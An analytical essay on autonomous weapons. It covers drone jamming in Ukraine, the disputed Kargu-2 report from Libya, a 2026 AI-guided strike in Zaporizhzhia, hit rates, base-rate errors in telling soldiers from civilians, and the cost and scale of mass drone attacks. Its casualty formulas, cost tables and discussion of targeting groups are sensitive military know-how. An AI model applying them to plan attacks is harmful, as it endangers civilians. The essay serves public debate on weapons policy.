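Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that jamming gave armed forces a clear incentive to use more autonomy. McAuliffe (2026) feared in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that such battlefield incentives would end targeting by humans completely.

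Jamming encourages autonomy but does not make it necessary. Both armies in Ukraine also control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their large-scale use to August 2024. A cable keeps the pilot in control, and most of the waiting drones use one. But cables don't help an owner who wants to launch thousands of weapons without thousands of pilots, which is the case that worries Russell most.

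A weapon can also keep working without a radio link while people still choose its target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites Ukrainian security agents who said that AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots and completed the attacks. If the pilots or planners had already picked the aircraft, as that account suggests, the software's role was closer to steering the drones onto chosen targets than to searching for targets.

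### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that drones hunted people without a radio link comes from one paragraph of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that larger armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

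The paragraph supports much less than headlines around the world, which suggested that robots had killed people by themselves for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out any particular attack, and a weapon that can attack without a connection may not have done so. The panel did not explicitly say that the autonomous weapons killed anyone, as an NPR report carried by WRVO (2021) pointed out. The Verge quoted the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the original those words refer to the forces' Pantsir air defence systems.

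It is also unclear how the panel could have known. Fighting and the pandemic kept its members mostly away from Libya, so they relied heavily on witnesses and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* asks how anyone could establish that the drones were autonomous without equipment to intercept their radio signals. The panel's paragraph ends with a footnote that reads only "Confidential source". Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* attributes the claim about the Kargu-2 to this source, but the footnote directly follows a sentence about jamming Haftar's drones.

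Turkey's denials do not settle the matter. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir accepts that the drone could technically attack by itself but says Turkish forces always have a person give the final order. He had an obvious reason to say so, and the manufacturer, which issued its own denial, had been advertising its machine-learning software for finding and hitting targets.

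Experts disagreed about how to read the paragraph. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could operate autonomously but said that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He also noted that artillery and rockets were firing in the same offensive, which makes it hard to tell what killed whom. Russell later wrote that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down the retreating fighters, but the panel's word was "remotely".

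The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the Libya strike was truly autonomous. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* explains that the drones may have picked out targets themselves, or may only have locked onto moving objects and followed them, as older homing weapons do. An observer on the ground could not have told the difference, because an autonomous drone looks just like a piloted one. Investigators have a better chance if they recover the software, as they did after the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026, though UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides may not settle the question.

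The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a drone advertised for autonomous attack had reached a war zone despite an embargo, but it does little to show that the drone itself chose whom to attack there.

### The comparison with landmines

Kallenborn calls the landmine a very simple form of autonomy because it explodes in response to a physical signal, although armed forces leave mines out of their discussions of autonomous weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* already describes Russian troops in Ukraine as "remotely mining" supply roads with waiting drones, even though operators launch the attacks.

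With both mines and autonomous weapons, time passes between the order and the killing. In that time, a ceasefire may begin or a family may come home to feed its animals. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints, that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) argues that loitering munitions can make both the time and place harder to predict.

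A longer wait makes a mistaken attack more likely, even if the software's accuracy stays the same. Suppose civilian vehicles that the software would mistake for military ones drive through the area at random times, on average once every 10 hours. If nothing else triggers an attack first, the chance that at least one such vehicle turns up is about 5 per cent in half an hour, 55 per cent in eight hours and 91 per cent in a day.

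The Red Cross recommends limits on how long autonomous weapons operate and how large an area they cover. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders could almost entirely avoid having to distinguish soldiers from civilians by using the drone only where they expect no civilians. That rule is reasonable for a short attack on an isolated position, but it becomes less reliable the longer the drone stays in the air, because the commander's information gets older. Nasu also accepts that the software may fail to recognise fighters who are wounded or want to surrender, and such fighters can be present even where civilians are not.

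In other ways a drone is unlike a mine. A mine stays where somebody put it, so people who know about a minefield can mark it and keep out, but they can't fence off the sky over several villages. A mine will also explode under a child or a soldier, while a drone may be able to tell them apart. The Harpy should ignore both, since, as Kallenborn told The Verge, a child walking down the street does not have a powerful radar. Weapons that use cameras are less safe in this respect, because the software might mistake the child for a soldier.

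Mines can also kill decades after a war. A drone, by contrast, can search for targets only until its power runs out, though its explosives may remain dangerous after that. In August 2026, Romanian army divers had to blow up two Russian-made drones floating near an offshore gas project, according to Ars Technica's *Russian drones found near vital European offshore gas site, get blown up* (2026).

The other advantage a drone may have over an ordinary mine is that its owner can recall it. Recall requires a working radio link. Jamming cuts that link, and it is also one of the main reasons to let a drone choose its own targets. An owner who expects jamming has to decide before launch how long the drone may search, without knowing who will enter the area in the meantime.

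## Accuracy: hitting a target and choosing the right one

When people enter an area that an autonomous weapon is searching, their safety depends on how well it picks targets and how well it hits them. Both abilities are called "accuracy". Hit probability is the chance that a weapon hits what it aims at. Discrimination is the ability to tell lawful targets from civilians and others whom the laws of war protect.

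An attack can hit the wrong target precisely or miss the right one. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency and had got the location wrong, an explanation China rejected. Drone pilots often have the opposite problem. They may be quite sure they are looking at an army truck, but crash the drone into a tree on the way to it.

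Terminal guidance makes a pilot more likely to hit the target, but whoever chooses the target must still distinguish legitimate targets from others. An autonomous weapon needs software that can do both.

### What the hit rates measure

Most of the published figures come from Ukraine and concern hit probability. Some of the best known appear in Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Frontline operators told Bondar that small piloted attack drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50 per cent. Interviewees also said that letting software fly the drone to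 its target raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

CSIS says this makes success three to four times more likely, but its figures allow for anything from 3.5 times (a rise from 20 to 70 per cent) to eight times (from 10 to 80 per cent). People from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers, but some of those companies sell the software, and agreement among interviewees is weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits. "Success" is also loosely defined. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its most vulnerable point.

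Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. He kept a count of the team's flights and reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 per cent ended with the drone hitting its intended target and exploding. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent.

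The 43 per cent figure depends on what Jajcay chose to count. In about another 10 per cent of flights, the drone hit the target but its charge failed to explode, so counting every hit would have raised the rate to about 53 per cent. Including the missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference would have lowered it to between 20 and 30 per cent.

A drone can also hit a vehicle and explode without disabling it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) estimates that 72 per cent of small piloted drones would hit an armoured vehicle that had no defences against drones, but only 50 per cent would disable it. Only 19 per cent would disable a well-defended vehicle. The inputs are rough estimates from interviews and combat footage, so the results illustrate the gap between hitting and disabling rather than measure it. According to the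 article, Ukrainian sources usually put the drones' effectiveness at 20 to 50 per cent, but the data are fragmentary.

Government totals are much larger but leave out the misses. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 drone hits confirmed by video in 2025, almost a third of them on people. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's production of FPV drones that year at close to three million. Dividing hits by production gives about 27 hits for every 100 drones, but this is only a rough guide because the ministry's total may include reusable drones that drop explosives and return, and armies don't launch every drone in the year they build it. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to document hits but not misses.

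All these figures for piloted drones are getting old. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Terminal guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that most of the Hornet strikes, carried out over three months, used AI for guidance and targeting. This shows that AI was used heavily, but not how well it worked, since there is no figure for hits.

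Trials can overstate how accurate a weapon will be in combat. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law hit its target in all of its first ten test launches, according to a *Le Monde* report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. In combat, a Ukrainian brigade reported success in about half of its first 20 uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

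Both results come from small samples and are less informative than they look. A module that worked 74 per cent of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of hitting ten out of ten. But if the true rate in combat were 75 per cent, as the people Bondar interviewed suggest, a brigade would have only about a one-in-seventy chance of doing as badly as this one did in twenty uses. The brigade may have been new to the equipment or faced unusually difficult conditions. Terminal guidance probably raises hit rates a good deal, but the brigade's result is a reason not to assume that every unit achieves 70 to 80 per cent.

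An attacker may not need a rate that high. Russell points out that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three if it worries about failure. If each weapon fails independently, there is a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Fog or jamming could stop all three together, so the real figure would be lower.

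Sending more weapons does not improve discrimination between soldiers and civilians. If the software has mistaken a farmer for a soldier, two extra weapons only make the farmer's death more likely.

### When lawful targets are rare

Software can recognise an object correctly without determining whether it is a legitimate target. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system that can identify infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. A drone using it would recognise civilian cars equally well whether it was programmed to avoid them or attack them.

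The law also depends on things that a camera may not show. Soldiers are no longer lawful targets once they surrender, and civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls such judgements considerably more difficult than locating and killing people. Recognition gets harder in fog, darkness and crowded streets, and both armies in Ukraine put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. Developers there have to keep retraining their software on new images as the enemy changes its methods.

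Even very good software can pick mostly wrong targets if few of the people it scans are lawful targets. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are lawful targets. If the software flags 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 5 per cent of everyone else, it flags 19 lawful targets and 49 other people.

| | Lawful targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
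| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 people flagged, 49 (72 per cent) are not lawful targets. Yet the software has classified 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate.

This happens because 5 per cent of 980 people is more than twice the number of lawful targets in the town. Statisticians call the share of targets in the population the base rate, and in the town it is only 2 per cent. At a front-line position where 500 of the 1,000 people are lawful targets, the same software would flag 475 of them and 25 others, so only 5 per cent of those flagged would be mistakes. An army could test the software there, get excellent results and then use it in the town.

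Making the software better at finding soldiers would hardly help. If it caught all 20 lawful targets, 49 of the 69 people flagged would still be the wrong people. It has to raise fewer false alarms. To keep mistakes below one in ten of those flagged, it could wrongly flag only about two of the 980, or 0.2 per cent.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the software flagged only people whom both checks identified as targets, it would pick out about 18 lawful targets and two or three other people. But errors on two pictures of the same person are not independent, because a farmer with a long tool over one shoulder may look like a soldier with a rifle in both.

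A human sentry who wrongly suspects one passer-by in twenty will also suspect mostly civilians. But the sentry can shout a question or ask a local officer who someone is, while a drone that has lost its radio link has fewer ways to find out.

When a weapon hits more often, mistakes in choosing targets do more harm. Suppose the owner sends one drone against each of the 68 people flagged, and each drone that hits kills only the person it was aiming at. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, about three lawful targets and seven others die. At 75 per cent, about 14 lawful targets and 37 others die. Wrongful deaths make up the same proportion of the total at both rates, but there are five times as many at the higher rate.

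The error rates in this example are invented, and the hit rates from Ukraine cannot replace them because a drone that destroys an ambulance may count as a hit. To measure discrimination, someone would have to establish who was in each vehicle and what they were doing, and count the people the software detected and left alone.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia is unusual because investigators recovered evidence of what the software was looking for. The main published account, Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

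The drone looked like a model aeroplane and flew in a group of about six. The investigators believe that its operators chose the petrol station and that its software most likely chose the propane tanks there.

The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had been running for safety; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

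Investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone by remote control. It does not show that software chose the target, because older drones can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link.

The evidence for that came from a small commercial computer on board, a type that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of object it was meant to attack. Meduza notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, with a camera and computer but no antenna.

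Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The American chip company Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs of two other drones showed its computers. Nvidia does not sell that model in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. The Ukrainian account is the only source for the code and this drone's flight. Bondar told the *Times* that the computer was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI.

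If the account is right, the immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone missed what its software had aimed at. Nothing suggests that the software mistook the three people for propane tanks. But even if the drone had hit its target, it would have exploded at a petrol station in a city, because people had sent it there. Local air defence officials say Russia has tested these drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres, but why it chose those targets is unclear.

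Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the *Times* that "in a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie". The case resembles the Terminator's relentless search more than Skynet's rebellion. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

### Whether better recognition would spare civilians

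The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Frightened, angry or exhausted soldiers sometimes kill people they should have spared, and robots don't experience fear, anger or exhaustion. The American and British delegations made a similar argument in Geneva.

The argument is stronger when the alternative is an artillery shell. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because unguided bombs and shells cannot detect what they are about to hit. A weapon with a camera and even mediocre software could steer away from a school bus.

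Better hit probability can also protect civilians. CSIS reports that units using AI navigation can often use one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine they once needed. Using fewer drones means fewer explosive charges that might crash in the wrong place, which is how the three people in Zaporizhzhia died.

Russell's reply to the delegations, that armies might use the weapons more often and against different people, also applies to Arkin. Arkin assumes that nothing else would change, which Russell compares to expecting armies to use cruise missiles only where they would once have used spears.

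Total civilian deaths equal the number of attacks times the average number of civilians killed in each. If better target recognition halves the deaths per attack, but armies attack three times as often because the weapons are cheap and put no pilot at risk, total civilian deaths rise by half. To show that autonomous weapons would save lives overall, Arkin's supporters need evidence about how governments would use them as well as about the software.

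Russell also doubts that every owner will keep the weapons' "humanitarian setting" at 100 per cent. He thinks it is contradictory to claim that well-trained soldiers break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to use robots to break them. Arkin's supporters can avoid the contradiction by limiting their claim to armies that try to obey the law. That narrower claim is plausible, but it leaves out everyone else who might obtain the weapons.

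Piloted drones in Ukraine offer a partial test. An FPV pilot can watch the target almost until impact, so these drones should make it easier to spare civilians than artillery does. But the Institute for the Study of War collected reports from Ukrainian officials of 117 Russian FPV attacks on civilian targets between August and December 2025. Most hit civilian vehicles such as cars and buses. The institute describes the list as a sample. It surely misses many attacks, since it includes only one in the Kherson region, where the institute has seen extensive evidence of them.

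A United Nations commission found in October 2025 that short-range Russian drone attacks were part of a coordinated policy that forced thousands of people to flee, and that the attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. One Russian drone group warned residents near the front that it considered "any vehicle" in the area a legitimate target. Better cameras or software would not have protected people from operators who had already decided to attack them.

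Evidence from the same war partly supports Arkin's side. The institute cites a United Nations finding that 95 per cent of the civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although the two armies had roughly similar numbers of drones. Investigators have much less access to Russian-held areas, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a gap this large suggests that orders and military culture matter more than the equipment. An army that wants to spare civilians may well use better recognition to do so, but having the technology does not make an army want to spare them.

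### When accuracy is the danger

Software that can tell soldiers from civilians can, in principle, sort people in other ways. Russell warns that somebody could program many small weapons to kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. Nobody is known to have done this with autonomous weapons, but the danger increases as the weapons get better at telling people apart.

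Bombs are badly suited to killing one group that lives among others, because they also kill the attacker's supporters and destroy homes that the attacker may want to keep. Gunmen can select their victims, but they have to go from house to house, and some may refuse to kill. An autonomous weapon that could select its targets would remove these obstacles.

Such an attacker could also tolerate more errors than a lawful army could. If 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people belong to a persecuted minority, software that flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else will flag 800 members of the minority and 900 other people. No army could lawfully select targets of any kind with software that inaccurate, but an attacker who does not care about the 900 has still found most of the minority.

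No camera can reliably identify ethnicity or religion, so real software might do much worse than this. Poor accuracy would not necessarily stop people from using it, because those who commit such crimes have often accepted crude evidence. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, killers at roadblocks chose victims by the ethnicity printed on their identity cards.

Protesters gathered in a square are easier to pick out, because being there is enough to identify them. A government might hesitate to shell a square in its own capital, since shells would also hit shops, offices and its own police. A more precise autonomous weapon would reduce that damage, and the government would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens.

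Finding one named person by face is much harder. If software searches a city of a million people and wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false matches for a single target. The Terminator faced a similar problem when it found several Sarah Connors in the phone book, and it set out to kill each of them in turn. An assassin willing to kill strangers might do the same, but a lawful army could not.

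These cases help explain why Russell thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy. If the only objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot identify people correctly, better software will eventually remove that objection, but it would also make it easier to kill people because of who they are.

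## Cost and numbers: killing without one operator per weapon

A weapon that can tell people apart is far more dangerous if someone can send thousands of them at once. Piloted drones make that hard because an FPV pilot steers one drone at a time. An army with 500 pilots and a million drones can attack with only 500 drones at once. Breaking Defense makes a comparison with rifles, noting that they may be easy to obtain but one person cannot aim and fire thousands of them at once.

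This limit is easy to miss in a long war, because each pilot can fly many drones in turn. In December 2026 a Russian deputy defence minister said that the armed forces had trained more than 7,000 FPV operators that year, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны заявили о подготовке 7 тыс. операторов FPV-дронов за 2026 год* (2026). If 7,000 pilots each flew three drones a day, they would use about 7.7 million in a year. That is more than the 7.3 million FPV drones that Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia intends to build in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. But those pilots cannot have more than 7,000 drones in the air at once, and a surprise attack depends on how many strike together, because people take cover after the first explosions.

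If software chooses the targets, the size of an attack depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy, transport and launch, rather than on the number of operators.

Terminal guidance raises the limit much less. If a flight takes ten minutes and software steers for the last 30 seconds, the pilot is busy for nine and a half minutes instead of ten and can fly only about 5 per cent more drones.

Attackers can already send large numbers of weapons at buildings without a pilot for each, because a long-range drone can fly to fixed coordinates. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to try to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range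 Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Autonomous target selection would let attackers do the same to people and vehicles, which move, so attackers may not know where they are at launch.

### Who is still needed

An attack with 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots if each drone has its own, which is more than Russia says it trained this year. If one person supervises every hundred drones, the same attack needs 100 supervisors.

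The saving in labour is smaller once the launch crews are included. If two people can prepare and launch 20 drones in an hour, launching 10,000 within an hour takes 500 crews, or 1,000 people. The total then falls from 11,000 people to 1,100, a tenth of the original number rather than a hundredth. Removing the 100 supervisors as well would cut the remaining staff by only 9 per cent, so saving labour is a weak reason to give up supervision altogether. Jamming is a stronger reason, because supervisors cannot intervene without a working radio link.

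If a supervisor's hundred drones all reach their targets within 20 minutes, that leaves an average of 12 seconds to check each attack.

Somebody also has to move the drones to the launch site, charge their batteries and find the enemy. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine that brigade and battalion commanders have screens showing who is moving where, using pictures from reconnaissance drones. Autonomous weapons could do some of this searching, but somebody would still have to decide where to send them. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes small Ukrainian swarms in which one pilot directs several drones that coordinate with one another. "You set the target and they do the rest," one officer said. People make the decisions about lethal force in advance.

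Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 shows how much human work would remain without an operator for each drone. President Volodymyr Zelensky said at the time that the 117 drones had as many operators and that the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. Autonomous software might have replaced the pilots, but not the agents who smuggled the drones into Russia or the planners who worked out where the bombers would be.

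Launching weapons could take much less labor. Russell pointed out in 2022 that companies routinely put on aerobatic displays with more than 3,000 quadcopters without needing thousands of people on the ground. Those drones carry no explosives, though, and they follow planned routes from a prepared site while nobody tries to stop them.

### From launches to deaths

A simple formula turns the size of an attack into expected casualties, counting only deaths:

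expected deaths = number launched × chance of arriving × chance of finding a target × chance of killing

Each chance applies only to the weapons that got through the step before. Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 weapons, half arrive, 40 per cent of those find a target, and half of those kill one person. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1,000. If better defences cut the chance of arriving to 5 per cent, expected deaths fall to 100.

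The attacker could respond by sending more weapons. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* puts the price of a cheap Ukrainian drone at $500. At that price, the weapons alone would cost the following amounts.

| | Launched | Arrive | Find a target | Kill | Expected deaths | Cost of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defence | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Strong defence | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | $5 million |
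| Strong defence, larger attack | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1,000 | $50 million |

A rich government could easily afford the larger attack, but a small armed group probably could not. The larger attack also needs ten times as many launch crews and is much harder to prepare in secret.

The chances in the table are invented, and the real ones vary enormously. An American drone competition gives a rough guide to the chance of arriving, even without an enemy. Officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, said that only 24 per cent of drones in the first round reached 10 kilometres. If the chance of arriving were 0.24 instead of 0.5, the original attack would kill 480 people. In the second round, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. That is a big improvement, though a model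 can pass such a test even if some of its drones don't arrive.

An average can also hide two very different outcomes. If there is a 50 per cent chance that fog grounds the whole attack, and every weapon arrives otherwise, the average is still 1,000 deaths, but the actual result will be either around 2,000 or none.

Adding weapons stops increasing the number of deaths when targets run out. If only 500 people are in the area, 10,000 weapons cannot kill 1,000, and many weapons may dive at the same person. A swarm could waste fewer weapons because its members can share data on which targets are already assigned. The formula counts anything the software identifies as a target, so the deaths include people the attacker did not mean to kill.

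### What the factories produce

Ukraine and Russia already make small attack drones in the numbers that the capability argument requires. In July 2026, Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Firsov estimates 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026, not counting interceptors, bombers and fixed-wing models. The two figures are compatible, but the first comes from a president promoting his country's industry and the second is a soldier's estimate.

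Purchasing records support the direction of growth. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The agency had signed contracts for 5.5 times as many, so orders were growing faster than deliveries.

Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, has said that Russian companies can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or almost 5.5 million a year. He gave the figure, which is for capacity rather than output, in a Kommersant interview summarised in vg-news.ru's *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make more than 7 million this year, 3 million more than in 2025. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate Russian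 production, Russia to impress its enemies and Ukraine to win aid from its allies, but even the lower figure is very large. Neither government gives a unit price.

No reliable public figures show how many attack drones China's armed forces buy or what they pay for them. China's role as a supplier matters at least as much. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, explains that Ukraine and Russia can each build so many drones because they use cheap, mass-produced Chinese components. Since China makes these parts, it could presumably equip its own forces on a similar scale.

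The United States is far behind Ukraine in drone numbers. It plans to acquire more than 200,000 small attack drones by the end of 2027 through its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme. The War Department ordered 30,000 in the first round and intended to order 60,000 more in September 2026, according to its *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. If Zelensky's figure is right, Ukraine makes about 27,000 drones a day, nearly as many as the first American order.

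Even that order ran late. Roblin found that by 25 August, more than five months after the competition ended, the official tracker listed 22,320 drones as ordered and only 13,440 as delivered. The military is not allowed to buy drones with Chinese components, and there were not enough parts from elsewhere.

American drones also cost more. The War Department budgeted an average of $5,000 for each of the first 30,000, ten times the $500 Ukrainian price, and expected the price to fall to $2,300 by the last round. By June 2026 the target had risen to about $3,000. The price of a small drone therefore depends on who makes the parts and how many they make, and a government that insists on a secure supply chain pays several times more.

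### Who chooses the targets

These drones kill and wound people on a large scale. Owen West and Travis Metz, who run the American programme, told the Senate that small one-way attack drones "now account for most casualties in Ukraine". Their testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026), gives no source. Commanders in the war, quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, also attribute most casualties to drones, putting the share at up to 70 to 80 per cent. That percentage doesn't measure how many people drones have killed, because casualties include the wounded and the share can rise when other weapons cause fewer casualties.

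People chose the targets of almost all of these drones. No government publishes the share that choose their own, but the few known cases are the group of about six drones at Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's tests in Crimea. The largest uncertain case is the Hornet, of which Ukraine used more than 10,000 over three months, mostly with AI. Even if every Hornet had chosen its own target, they would equal only about 0.4 per cent of the 2.5 million drones that Ukraine makes in three months at the rate Zelensky gave. There may be unreported cases among other models, but it would take very many such drones to raise the share much.

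Official descriptions can make the share sound higher. The War Department calls its planned 200,000 drones "artificial intelligence-enabled". The largest order in the second round, 14,000 drones, went to the Californian company Neros, which says its winning drone can fly itself to an "operator-selected target" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). This is terminal guidance, so the operator limit still applies.

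The casualties in Ukraine are therefore strong evidence for the capability argument's premise that cheap parts make large numbers of weapons affordable and that cheap weapons can kill a great many people. They are weak evidence for its premise about what happens when an attacker no longer needs a pilot for each weapon, because nobody has yet sent thousands of weapons to search for their own targets. They also show that a long enough war can produce mass casualties without removing the operator.

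### The container and the $200 weapon

Russell's best-known illustration, which he calls a "speculative scenario", goes well beyond anything in Ukraine. The weapons in it are smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and factories could eventually make them very cheaply. A regular shipping container could hold a million of them, and the owner could send them all out at once.

A million of the weapons Russell has in mind could just about fit in one shipping container. A standard 40-foot container has about 67 cubic metres of space, or 67 cubic centimetres per weapon, which is a cube about 4 centimetres on each side. That is close to the size Russell has in mind, but it leaves no room for packaging. The attack drones that armies now buy by the million are much bigger. If each came in a box half a metre square and 20 centimetres deep, the same container would hold about 1,300. Russell's illustration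 therefore depends on a weapon hundreds of times smaller than those in mass production.

Launching a million weapons within an hour would take 100,000 people if each crew of two launched 20. Russell's scenario therefore requires automatic launching as well as automatic targeting. With the chances from the original example, a million weapons would kill 100,000 people, and with the stronger defence they would kill 10,000. Either would be a catastrophe, so the argument holds even if the estimated death toll is far off.

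Nicholas Weaver is a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a small drone company. His *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), written soon after the film *Slaughterbots* came out, estimated that someone with $10 million could make weapons like those in the film for roughly $200 each, if enough were produced. Weaver called the design work "back-of-the-envelope" and did not build such a weapon.

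A million weapons would cost $200 million at Weaver's price of $200 each, $500 million at the Ukrainian price of $500, and $5 billion at the first American price of $5,000. A major government could pay any of these sums, but the price would matter much more to an armed group. Even if development cost nothing, $10 million would buy at most 50,000 weapons at Weaver's price and 2,000 at the American one.

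Nine years later, Weaver seems to have been right that small flying weapons would become cheap and common. But the $500 drones are larger than the weapons in the film, and most rely on a pilot to find the target, so their price is a poor guide to the cost of a tiny weapon that can search for a person by itself. Weaver also described "a real threat today" in 2017, but no attack like the one in the film has happened since. This could be because the weapons are harder to make than Weaver thought, or because nobody with the means has wanted to use them.

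Some of the gap between the film and reality is a matter of manufacturing rather than science. Russell told Breaking Defense that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that colleagues who work on drones could build one as a class project. He said Switzerland's defence department had made some to see whether they worked, "and they do". Mass production was the remaining barrier, though reliability outside demonstrations is probably one too.

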